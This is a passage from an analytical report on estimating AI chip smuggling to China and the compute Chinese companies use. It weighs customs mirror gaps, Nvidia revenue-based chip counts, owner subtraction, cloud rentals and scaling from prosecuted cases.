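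AI chips have no such range of tax rates, since a chip either needs a licence or doesn't. An analyst who wants to measure smuggling therefore has to estimate the ordinary gap itself. Fisman and Wei's importers were hiding goods from Chinese customs, whereas a chip smuggler mainly has to worry about American law and the authorities along the route. China discourages purchases of American AI chips, but its officials often ignore grey-market imports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A smuggled server might therefore be declared accurately in China even if it left the previous country under a false description.

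### The gap between Malaysia and China

*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the two countries' records of trade in servers, the computers that hold AI chips in data centres. It reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of $3.2 billion.

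Calling the gap "consistent with" smuggling is suitably cautious, because several lawful practices could also produce a gap like this, though some have effects much too small to matter.

Freight and insurance are the easiest explanation to dismiss. Exporters value goods at the port of departure ("free on board"), while China's import values include the cost of getting the goods to China. (The correction varies by country. AI Analytics explains that the standard US import figure excludes international freight.) If transport and insurance added a generous 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become $0.66 billion on arrival. To explain the whole gap, they would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers.

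Timing also explains little of the gap. Servers that left Malaysia in December 2023 and arrived in January 2024 would appear only in China's figures for the period. But China's recorded imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month's delay would explain roughly 5% of the gap. Servers that left at the end of 2025 and arrived in 2026 would appear only in Malaysia's figures, and if trade was growing, they would outweigh the earlier ones.

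#### Where a server comes from

Rules on the country of origin are a much more serious problem. Import statistics usually list goods by the country that made them, as China's do, while export statistics list goods by destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which resells them to a company in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import of Malaysian goods, so the two countries' records disagree even though everyone filled in the forms truthfully.

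Trade through Hong Kong is large enough for this to matter. So many goods pass through Hong Kong that it is the largest importer of processor chips in OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, with $61.2 billion in 2023, a fifth of the world total. The servers in the example could also be legal, because they might contain no AI chips, or they might contain H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence for part of the period.

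The same rules can also hide smuggling. In November 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said it had traced a rack of 72 restricted Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data centre to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte had legally delivered the rack in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If Chinese customs recorded such a rack by its true origin, it would count as an import from Taiwan, which would widen the China–Taiwan gap and leave the China–Malaysia gap unchanged. The $3.2 billion may therefore include lawful Malaysian servers that went through Hong Kong and omit smuggled Taiwanese servers that went through Malaysia.

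An analyst can partly test whether Malaysia recorded the supposedly missing exports under another destination by adding up its server exports to China, Hong Kong and Singapore. If the total is close to the server imports China records from Malaysia, the exports were in Malaysia's records. That would not prove the trade was legal, because some smuggled chips also reach the mainland through Hong Kong.

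Goods in transit can also add to the gap. Many countries leave goods that only pass through an airport or a free-trade zone out of their export statistics, but China may still record these goods as imports and attribute them to Malaysia.

#### What counts as a server

Product codes were not designed for AI hardware. Heading 8471 of the Harmonized System covers computers of all kinds, from laptops to AI servers. Its six-digit subdivisions are narrower, but none separates a server with eight AI chips from one with none. OEC uses one code for processors as a proxy for AI chips and another for computer units as a proxy for AI servers, but both codes also include a lot of hardware unrelated to AI.

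Narrow customs codes can create gaps even when both countries record the same shipment. If Malaysian customs classifies a machine as a complete server and Chinese customs classifies it as another kind of computer unit, the two records disagree under both codes. Combining the codes removes this gap, but it also brings in laptops and office computers, whose ordinary discrepancies may be larger than the amount smuggled.

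#### Testing the ordinary gap

Analysts can estimate the ordinary gap between two countries' records from trade that the chip controls should not have affected. Each comparison rules out some innocent explanations for a gap but has its own weakness.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The same countries and code before October 2022 | Long-standing differences in valuation, origin and classification | Malaysia's server industry has grown a great deal since then. |
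| An unrestricted product, such as laptops, in the same years | A change in shipping routes or record-keeping that affected all electronics | Different companies and distributors may handle it. |
| Malaysian servers sold to countries without chip controls | General under-recording of server exports by Malaysia | Sales to those countries may not pass through Hong Kong. |
| A broader group of computer codes | Different classification of the same machine | Ordinary computers may swamp the servers. |

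Differences between the two countries' records before the controls could explain the whole gap only if China was then recording more than six dollars of servers for every dollar Malaysia recorded. If China's figure was normally 50% higher than Malaysia's, which would be a large discrepancy, legitimate trade would account for $0.9 billion of the $3.8 billion and leave $2.9 billion unexplained.

The trade has changed since 2019 and 2020. A plant in the Malaysian state of Johor owned by Wiwynn, a Taiwanese server maker, began mass production of server racks in 2023, according to TrendForce (2025). Super Micro, an American server maker, began shipping from new capacity there by the end of 2024, at up to 5,000 racks a month. A comparison with 2019 or 2020 would not account for any lawful route from these plants to China through Hong Kong. Combining the first two comparisons in the table does not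 solve this problem, because laptops don't come from the new server plants. Malaysian server sales to other countries are a better comparison, if the analyst also accounts for sales through Hong Kong.

The timing of Malaysia's own controls also slightly weakens the case for smuggling. Malaysia has required permits for exporting or transshipping high-performance American AI chips only since 2025 (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026), so smugglers in 2024 did not have to evade a Malaysian permit requirement. They may still have wanted to hide the shipments from American investigators, or from suppliers who had forbidden resale. If monthly data showed that the gap widened when Malaysia introduced the permits, concealment from Malaysian customs would be a more likely cause than if the gap had already reached its full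 size in early 2024.

### From a dollar gap to computing power

Converting the gap to H100e requires a price per H100e, the conversion ratio k. The Supermicro smuggling case implies about $17,700. Older cases, which mostly involved Nvidia's Hopper chips, imply about $25,000. Dividing the $3.2 billion gap by these prices gives roughly 180,000 and 130,000 H100e.

This illustration assumes that every server in the gap held AI chips and that the two countries' records would otherwise have matched. If half the value came from ordinary servers, both figures would fall by half. The full amounts are about a fifth to just over a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025. That estimate covers all routes, so adding the Malaysian figure to it would count some chips twice.

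The price can easily be wrong by a large factor. Malaysian customs valued 72 servers it seized in June 2026 at 52.9 million ringgit, or about $180,000 each at the exchange rate reported that October. The 30 servers it seized in October were worth about $400,000 each. The servers in both seizures contained advanced AI chips, but a server's value depends on which chips it has and how many.

Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* relays a report by The Information that a network linked to the cloud company Megaspeed moved around 240,000 Nvidia chips to China in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify the report. The reported figures imply a price of at least $31,000 per chip, higher than in either of the smuggling cases, and at that price the Malaysian gap would represent only about 100,000 chips. The alleged shipments are worth more than twice the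 gap, so if the allegation is true, more than half of that trade by value is absent from the gap, either because it used other routes or took place in other years, or because it was missing from the customs records.

Declared values may also be too low, because importers have a reason to understate what servers cost to reduce their tax. The importers Fisman and Wei studied apparently understated values for this reason. Dividing an understated value by the true market price underestimates the number of chips.

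### Taiwan's shipments to Malaysia

Another customs series, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia, alarmed observers in early 2025. According to Tom's Hardware, these exports rose from $3.4 million in March 2023 to $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. The reported value of Malaysia's GPU imports from Taiwan reached $2.74 billion in April 2025 (GPUs are the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI). TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) puts the total for January to April at $6.45 billion, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024.

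The exact figures are uncertain. TrendForce gives $2.40 billion for computer systems in March 2025, about half a billion dollars more than Tom's Hardware, possibly because of a revision or a different definition. The difference is almost as large as all the server exports to China that Malaysia recorded in two years. The growth rates also depend heavily on the starting point. Exports in March 2025 were up 366% on a year earlier and more than 55,000% on March 2023, when there was hardly any trade. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* bases its headline on a comparison of April 2025 with 2023.

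Whatever the correct figure, a rise in shipments to Malaysia doesn't show that any of the goods went on to China. Malaysia was building many data centres at the time. Microsoft was preparing three under a $2.2 billion investment, and Alibaba Cloud opened its third in the country in July 2025. Chips in an Alibaba data centre in Malaysia might serve Chinese users, but they would not be smuggled. The plants in Johor also needed parts for servers they would sell abroad. Buyers also had a reason to hurry, because the American AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to many countries, was due to take effect in May 2025.

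These explanations do not rule out smuggling. The United States was worried enough to ask Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Malaysia's trade minister said in March 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Comparing Malaysia's imports with worldwide imports of AI-related goods, which Federal Reserve staff chart monthly from January 2022, could show whether Malaysia's grew unusually fast, but only a series that follows the chips after they arrive can distinguish use in Malaysia from diversion.

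The shipments Taiwan reported for 2024 and the first four months of 2025 total about $11.3 billion. Even if the entire $3.2 billion mirror gap consisted of those goods, it would account for only 28% of them, and less once the rest of 2025 is included. The surge is therefore compatible with large-scale smuggling and with most of the hardware staying in Malaysia or going to lawful buyers elsewhere.

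After the American licence rule of November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. This pause may soon provide a better test of what causes the gap between Malaysia's and China's customs records. If Taiwan's exports to Malaysia collapse and the gap stays the same after existing stocks have run down, diverted Taiwanese servers probably weren't the main cause.

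### Following chips from Taiwan

Customs data can also help estimate where the world's chips go. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, an open database published in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. The Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) explains that the database uses the fact that nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Packaging is the manufacturing step that joins the processor to its memory and prepares it for mounting in a computer.

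A global total is easier to estimate when nearly every chip leaves from one place, because that place's exports are close to the world supply, apart from chips that stay there or come from other producers. Adding up every country's imports would count the same chip each time it crossed a border, perhaps first inside a module and later inside a server. Domestic production data cover chips that never appear in import records, such as Chinese-made chips that stay in China.

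Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* reports the explorer's estimates that the US share of newly supplied compute was roughly 60 to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received about 18% of the chips by number, nearly twice its share of the compute, because many of its chips were weaker models.

Smuggling can still distort the split between countries in an estimate that starts from a bottleneck. Taiwan's records may correctly show a server going to Malaysia, but unless a later record shows that it went on to China, an estimate based on customs data alone will count its compute in Malaysia. The world total will still be right, but Malaysia's share will be too high and China's too low. The mirror gap might help correct this, but only after an analyst has removed Malaysian-made servers and other lawful trade from it.

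### Counting individual shipments

Unlike national totals, individual trade records sometimes list the exact chip that crossed a border, which avoids the problem of broad product codes. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used such records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

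A few large transactions make up most of that figure. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the investigation, one Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in a single day in March 2025, about 65% of the total. Some of the valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and had suspiciously round import values. This casts doubt on the paperwork but does not prove that the goods were smuggled. Vietnam has chip-testing facilities, so some chips may have been sent there legitimately.

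C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, often as part of much larger contracts. The chips cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would contain roughly 440 chips, far fewer than the 130,000 to 180,000 H100e in the illustration for Malaysia.

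An earlier investigation by All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a research group working with the organisation INPACT, had found even less: six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. One route ran from Taiwan through Vietnam to a company in Suzhou.

The $13.4 million C4ADS count and the $3.2 billion mirror gap differ by a factor of about 240, but they are compatible. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly named, while the mirror gap includes all servers for which the two countries' records disagree. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, which is reasonable because smugglers have little to gain from naming a banned chip on a customs form. The count alone cannot show how large the understatement is. It is useful mainly because analysts can investigate each transaction and learn which routes and companies are involved.

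### When both records are wrong

The mirror gap includes a smuggled server only if the two countries' records differ. The 72 servers seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 were bound for another Asian country and described as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The 30 servers seized there in October were also falsely described, and customs officials suspected the same syndicate in both cases. They did not name the final destination of either shipment.

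Suppose a shipment like these had reached China. If the importer had declared servers, Chinese customs would have recorded servers that Malaysia had not recorded as server exports, and the gap would have widened. If the importer had declared computer components, as the exporter did, both countries would have recorded components instead of servers, and the gap would have stayed the same. Goods that neither country records also leave the gap unchanged.

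An analyst can look for unusually high prices among the components, since a box worth hundreds of thousands of dollars is unlikely to contain ordinary computer parts. But this works only if the declared value is roughly accurate. The $3.2 billion could overstate smuggling through Malaysia if it includes lawful trade through Hong Kong, or understate it if both countries recorded some servers as something else.

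## Chip sales, known owners and rented capacity

Nvidia gets paid for a chip even if a smuggler later misdeclares it at customs, so the company's accounts cover chips that customs records miss. Estimators use these accounts to estimate how many chips Nvidia has sold, then subtract the chips whose owners they know. They call the remainder the residual. In terms of the earlier electricity example, total sales are the proxy and the known owners' chips are the baseline. Any error in either figure carries over into the residual.

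### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but not how many chips of each model it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data explains how to estimate those numbers from revenue. The calculation starts with Nvidia's "Compute" revenue, which excludes networking equipment and was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025 and $111 billion in the next nine months. Epoch AI subtracts 1 to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models based mostly on executives' remarks to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

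In the year to January 2025, Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) brought in about 80% of its compute revenue, or $82 billion. Dividing that by Epoch AI's central price of $28,200 gives a rough estimate of 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's price range for 2024, $25,000 to $32,000, would give between 2.6 million and 3.3 million. The price range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so some of the revenue pays for other components.

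Epoch AI can check the result against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwells outside China by October 2025. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the second figure amounts to 3 million chips. The revenue model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. Its total of 6.84 million chips is about 2% below Huang's 7 million.

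The model matches Huang's figures less closely in computing power than in chip counts, because a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100e. It has 460,000 fewer Blackwells than Huang's figures, equivalent to about 1.15 million H100e. Its 300,000 additional Hoppers offset only part of this, leaving it about 850,000 H100e short. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high, but it does not resolve the difference.

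The Hopper half of this comparison is also a weaker test than it seems. Huang put revenue from the 4 million Hoppers at $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each, whereas Epoch AI's split of the revenue implies about $126 billion, or 5 million chips at that price. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the researchers fixed a bug that had kept prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so they raised their price assumptions slightly, and the count ended up almost where it had been. Using Nvidia's figure to set prices is sensible, but that figure can't then confirm the count. The Blackwell estimate, which is still 15% too low, is probably a better guide to the model's accuracy.

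Huang's figures exclude China, so they don't cover the chips Nvidia designed for that market. For the H20, Epoch AI relies on press reports of prices between $10,000 and $15,000 and on Nvidia's disclosures about its Chinese revenue.

### Subtracting the known owners

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of chip owners assigns the sales estimates to buyers. The largest are the five American "hyperscalers": Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia regularly tells investors that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data centre revenue, but doesn't say how much each buys. Epoch AI splits that revenue using analysts' estimates and checks the result against the companies' capital spending. For 2025 it gives Microsoft 21%, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7 to 8%.

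Large customers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, they buy (1 − h·d) / (1 − d) times as many chips per dollar as the market average. With h at one half and discounts of 5 to 10%, they get 3 to 6% more chips per dollar.

Epoch AI uses different records to estimate other owners' compute. For Elon Musk's company xAI, it adds up the capacity of the two big data centres in Memphis, which was about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025. For CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, it infers about 852,000 H100e, including chips waiting to be installed, from the company's published power capacity. It estimates official sales to Chinese customers mostly from the revenue of chip models sold only in China.

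That leaves roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Smaller AI cloud companies, known as neoclouds, may own most of it. Some belongs to projects promoted by governments outside the United States, and Tesla has disclosed that it owns 120,000 H100e. The remainder also includes smuggled chips, since most of them seem to have passed through server assemblers or small Asian cloud companies. Epoch AI has no full breakdown, so the remainder is at most a very loose upper limit on smuggling.

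The residual is also sensitive to the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia compute, which Epoch AI puts at around 60%. If the share were 65%, the residual would fall from 25% to 20% of the total, a drop of one fifth. An error of 5% in Nvidia's total sales matters much less, because Epoch AI calculates most owners' holdings as shares of that total, so they grow or shrink with it.

Epoch AI's estimates also contain a timing error, because they credit chips to their eventual owner when Nvidia records the sale. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, so chips the assembler still holds already count as Microsoft's or Meta's. The estimates exclude Nvidia's own unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

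#### One subtraction error

Epoch AI published the owners database on 6 April 2026 and corrected it nine days later. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the calculation had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category "Other". Those chips were therefore counted under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated "Other" and the world total by about 1 million H100e each, or around 5% of the world total.

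A 5% error is tolerable in an estimate of the world's total compute, but this error is one and a half times Epoch AI's central estimate of all smuggling to China, which is 660,000 H100e. An analyst looking for smuggled chips in the uncorrected residual could have mistaken the bookkeeping error for them.

This kind of mistake is easy to check for because the owners' holdings should add up to total sales. Epoch AI's correction made the two databases consistent again. The same check would not detect an error that gave Amazon 2% too few of the chips and a neocloud 2% too many, because the total would be the same.

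### The chips missing from Megaspeed's sites

Subtraction works better for a single company whose chips someone can physically count. The best public case is Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported 136,000 or more GPUs, of which Nvidia found about 86,000. According to the Thai news outlet Thairath's account of Bloomberg's investigation, the import figures come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data from Megaspeed's founding in 2023 to November 2025, and the hardware was valued at $4.6 billion. The missing 50,000 GPUs are 37% of the imports, so fairly large errors in the data would still leave a gap. Even if the import count were 5% too high and the inventory 5% too low, about 39,000 GPUs would be missing.

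Converting the missing chips to computing power is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them were B200s, a Blackwell model, which gives about 111,000 H100e. Thairath reports only that more than half of the imports were Blackwells. If just over half of the imports were Blackwells and the missing chips had the same mix, the total would be about 90,000 H100e.

An inventory can show that chips are missing, but not where they went. When Nvidia counted, some could have been in warehouses, in transit or at sites it did not visit. Megaspeed could also have sold some to lawful buyers outside China. These explanations are still possible, but they would have to cover more than a third of everything the company had imported, which is a lot of expensive hardware to keep in storage. Records of deliveries and resales would settle most of the question.

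Megaspeed rejects the allegations, saying in a statement relayed by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC that it operates from Singapore and follows all applicable rules, including US export controls. By the same account, Nvidia said that it had found no evidence of diversion, and that Megaspeed was owned and run entirely outside China, with no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS, by contrast, uses Megaspeed as an example of opaque corporate ownership. Nvidia's reply also does not explain the 50,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* notes that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors and other intermediaries, so it may not be able to tell where they all end up.

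The 86,000 chips that Nvidia did find may also serve Chinese users, because Megaspeed rents capacity to Alibaba. Chips rented out this way would not show up as missing in an inventory of Megaspeed's sites.

### Capacity rented abroad

Rented chips are a problem for any estimate based on ownership. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the database assigns compute to the company that provides it, even when another company uses it. A Chinese company's rented chips are therefore counted in the known owners' holdings, and subtracting those holdings also removes the rented chips from the estimate.

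The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the capacity under construction in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years. It also reports that the Chinese internet company Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. An estimator who knew only the total price of the Tencent deal, and divided it by the purchase price of a B200, would get about 32,000 chips instead of 15,000. Tencent is paying $80,000 per chip, around twice what a B200 costs to buy, presumably because the payment also covers the building, electricity and the provider's profit.

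King (2026) concludes in the May post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from about 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

#### The upper bound

To reach the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million or so H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting the part of that which the leading American AI developers use through the clouds leaves about 11 million. King then sorts through Epoch AI's "Other" category, which lowers the total to about 9 million.

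This figure includes every chip still on the list, on the assumption that all of them are for rent and that a Chinese customer could be renting any of them. But cloud companies have many other customers and need chips for themselves. Google owns about a quarter of the world's compute and uses some of it to rank advertisements and answer searches. The 9 million is therefore the size of the market in which Chinese companies rent, and King calls that number outsized compared with what has been reported.

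It isn't a strict maximum either, because subtracting too much would make it too low. King counts developers' data centres that opened as late as May 2026, reasoning that chips take three to six months to install and test. If some of those sites contain chips sold in 2026, the calculation removes chips that were never in the 20 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* has since estimated the compute used by five developers, including Meta and xAI. Anyone who redoes King's calculation with those figures should leave out Meta and xAI to avoid repeating the Oracle mistake, because removing companies without a cloud business has already removed their chips.

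#### The lower bound

The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. It depends on the reports being accurate and the capacity being in use. Some of the capacity may not be in use yet, since King describes Chinese companies as renting, or about to rent, a sizeable amount in Malaysia. A list of deals could also count the same chip under two providers, because Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again.

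King thinks the true amount is probably around 670,000 if the reports are right. This seems too low for a best guess, because it would mean that hardly any rentals went unreported, and small deals rarely make the news. Some of the reported capacity may not be running yet, which would make the estimate too high, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The gap between the bounds is due to one unknown, the share of rentable compute that Chinese customers have taken. The lower bound of 670,000 corresponds to a share of about 7%, and the upper bound of 9 million to 100%. Better data on chip sales would hardly narrow this range, but a few large cloud companies could narrow it a great deal by disclosing what share of their capacity Chinese customers use.

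### Two ways to a total for China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimates all the compute available to Chinese companies, wherever the chips are. Two analysts wrote separate articles and say they did not compare results until both had finished. Aqib Zakaria counted the supply of chips, Nick Corvino estimated the demand for computing, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

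#### Counting the supply

Zakaria's total has four parts:

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Capacity rented from the cloud | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

The figures for legal purchases are the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies. These purchases include about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e, although the H20's large memory bandwidth arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models. Huawei supplied more than three quarters of the Chinese-made compute, but it is unclear how well its chips perform in practice.

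Rented capacity is the largest part of the estimate and one of the least certain. Zakaria gave each known cluster a range of possible sizes, and the biggest variable was a site in Johor that Oracle operates for ByteDance. He then multiplied the total to account for unreported rentals. The reported deals don't show how large this multiplier should be, and it is one reason his figure is 50% higher than King's lower bound. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what proportion of their compute served Chinese companies, and none told him.

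He also doubts that Chinese companies can use the foreign clusters for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that this delay would not prevent training. The objection looks right, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres.

ChinaTalk gives the whole estimate a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. These limits are the sums of the four lower ends (1.75 million) and the four upper ends (4.8 million). Adding the ends this way gives a true 90% interval only if all four estimates tend to be too low or too high together. If their errors are independent, all four are unlikely to be near the same end, and a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range may still reflect the uncertainty better, since the four intervals depend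 heavily on judgement.

Chinese official statistics offer a partial check on the number of chips inside the country. The first three rows of the table add up to 1.8 million H100e. A commenter on the article cites a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). An H100 performs just under one petaflop in 16-bit arithmetic, so if the speech used that measure, the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100s. That would be close to the table's total, but the official series is hard to interpret. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788,000 petaflops for June 2025 and a forecast by the research firm IDC of 1,037,000 for the end of the year. Either China added compute much faster than IDC expected, or the two official figures measure different things.

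#### Estimating the demand

Corvino estimated that Chinese AI systems keep 237,000 H100e busy around the clock with tasks such as answering users' requests, ranking videos and analysing surveillance footage. He also estimated that deployed chips are busy about 55% of the time, so this work needs about 431,000 H100e. He added 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. He then assumed that only 20% of China's whole fleet is working at any moment, because many chips are in transit, in reserve or idle between training runs. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives a fleet of 2.8 million H100e.

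The last step, which matters most, calculates the estimate as N = B / u, where B is the 558,000 and u is the assumed fleet utilisation. Corvino's plausible range for u is 10 to 30%, which puts N between 1.9 million and 5.6 million H100e. He says that one percentage point of utilisation changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100e, but this is the average over the whole range. Because u is in the denominator, the effect is greater at low values. Going from 10% to 11% lowers N by about 500,000 H100e, from 20% to 21% by about 130,000, and from 29% to 30% by about 64,000.

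A more basic problem is that the 20% doesn't match the number it is applied to. ChinaTalk defines it as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are working at a given moment, but the 558,000 it divides by 20% includes idle chips added in the previous step. The chips at work are the 237,000 plus about 34,000 busy with training, averaged over the year. Dividing these 271,000 by 20% gives about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure. The published 2.8 million requires treating the 20% as the share of chips in service at all, which would mean that four out of five had not yet been put to use.

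The match between the two articles is therefore weak evidence for 2.8 million. Applying the definition consistently puts the demand estimate below the bottom of the supply interval, though a fleet utilisation of 10% would bring it back up to 2.7 million. Several of the workload figures are also guesses. Corvino set Chinese companies' use of AI services at about 40% of the American level, and is least confident about the 45,000 H100e he assigned to surveillance, military and industrial systems. The supply count is better supported, at least for chips that companies sold openly.

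### China's share of the world's compute

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from about 5% to 15%, mainly because they don't all count the same chips. For example, the chips in Oracle's Johor cluster are American when counted by owner. In customs records they are Malaysian imports, and in ChinaTalk's total the ones that ByteDance uses are Chinese.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives the lowest estimate of Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute, just over 5% at the end of 2025. It counts chips, including Huawei's, that companies based in mainland China bought through official channels, but not smuggled or rented chips. Chinese companies' holdings grew from roughly 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million two years later, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. Their share still fell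 because the rest of the world bought chips faster.

Smuggled chips could account for most of the difference between this figure and the 10% or so that Epoch AI estimates from customs records. Nvidia's total sales already include these chips, so they need to be added only to China's count. Adding 660,000 to China's 1.16 million and dividing by the total of 20 million gives about 9%.

| What counts as China's | Share of world compute |
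|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies bought officially | Just over 5% |
| The same, plus Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips | About 9% (7 to 14%) |
| Chips imported into China or made there | About 10% |
| Chips bought, smuggled or rented (ChinaTalk) | About 14% (9 to 24%) |
| Known supercomputers in China | 15% |

The difference between 5% and 10% does not measure smuggling, because customs records miss some smuggled chips and the import estimate also includes chips that foreign companies own in China. The two databases may also cover different Chinese manufacturers and different months. The 15% comes from a list of known machines, so its closeness to ChinaTalk's 14% is probably a coincidence.

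Errors in the world total have little effect on any of these shares. The Oracle mistake, which was larger than the whole estimate of smuggling, would have changed China's share by owner only from 5.8% to 5.5%. China's share would rise by about five percentage points if it included the million or so H100e that Chinese companies may rent abroad, which are now counted under their owners.

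## From detected smuggling cases to a total

Epoch AI started from a list of twelve alleged cases to estimate that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China. Including these chips raised China's share of world compute from 5% to 9% in the last table. Prosecutors and reporters uncovered the cases, so the list leaves out every scheme that nobody caught. It may also include chips that never reached China. An estimator has to correct for both problems, and the correction for uncaught schemes is much larger.

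### The scaling formula

Let C be the number of chips in all the detected cases and a the share of them that really were smuggled and arrived in China. The detection rate, d, is the fraction of smuggled volume that has surfaced in court cases or investigative reporting. The total is then:

T = C·a / d

Suppose the detected cases add up to 100,000 chips, of which 80% reached China.

| Detection rate | Total smuggled | Smuggled but undetected |
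|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800,000 | 720,000 |
| 25% | 320,000 | 240,000 |
| 80% | 100,000 | 20,000 |

Lowering the assumed detection rate from 25% to 10% adds 480,000 chips to the estimated total, while raising it to 80% removes only 220,000. This is why estimates of smuggling have upper limits far above their medians.

The formula is a version of the proxy model, with detected volume as the proxy, false or failed cases as the baseline, and d as the conversion ratio. Unlike in the electricity example, most of the proxy probably comes from the activity being measured, so an error in the baseline affects the estimate less. The conversion ratio is the weak point because it is uncertain by a factor of six or more.

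### What the cases establish

The largest case concerns Super Micro servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of them in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction, while claiming that it would use them itself. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

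The $2.5 billion that headlines usually quote is therefore the value of the purchases, and prosecutors explicitly trace about a fifth of it, $510 million, to China. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China through brokers, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did. It converts the full $2.5 billion to about 141,000 H100e, and at the same rate $510 million is about 29,000 H100e. With a at 80% and d at 25%, using the smaller figure instead of the larger one lowers the estimated total by 360,000 H100e.

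Ting-Wei Sun, whom the indictment describes as a broker and "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many of the servers reached China.

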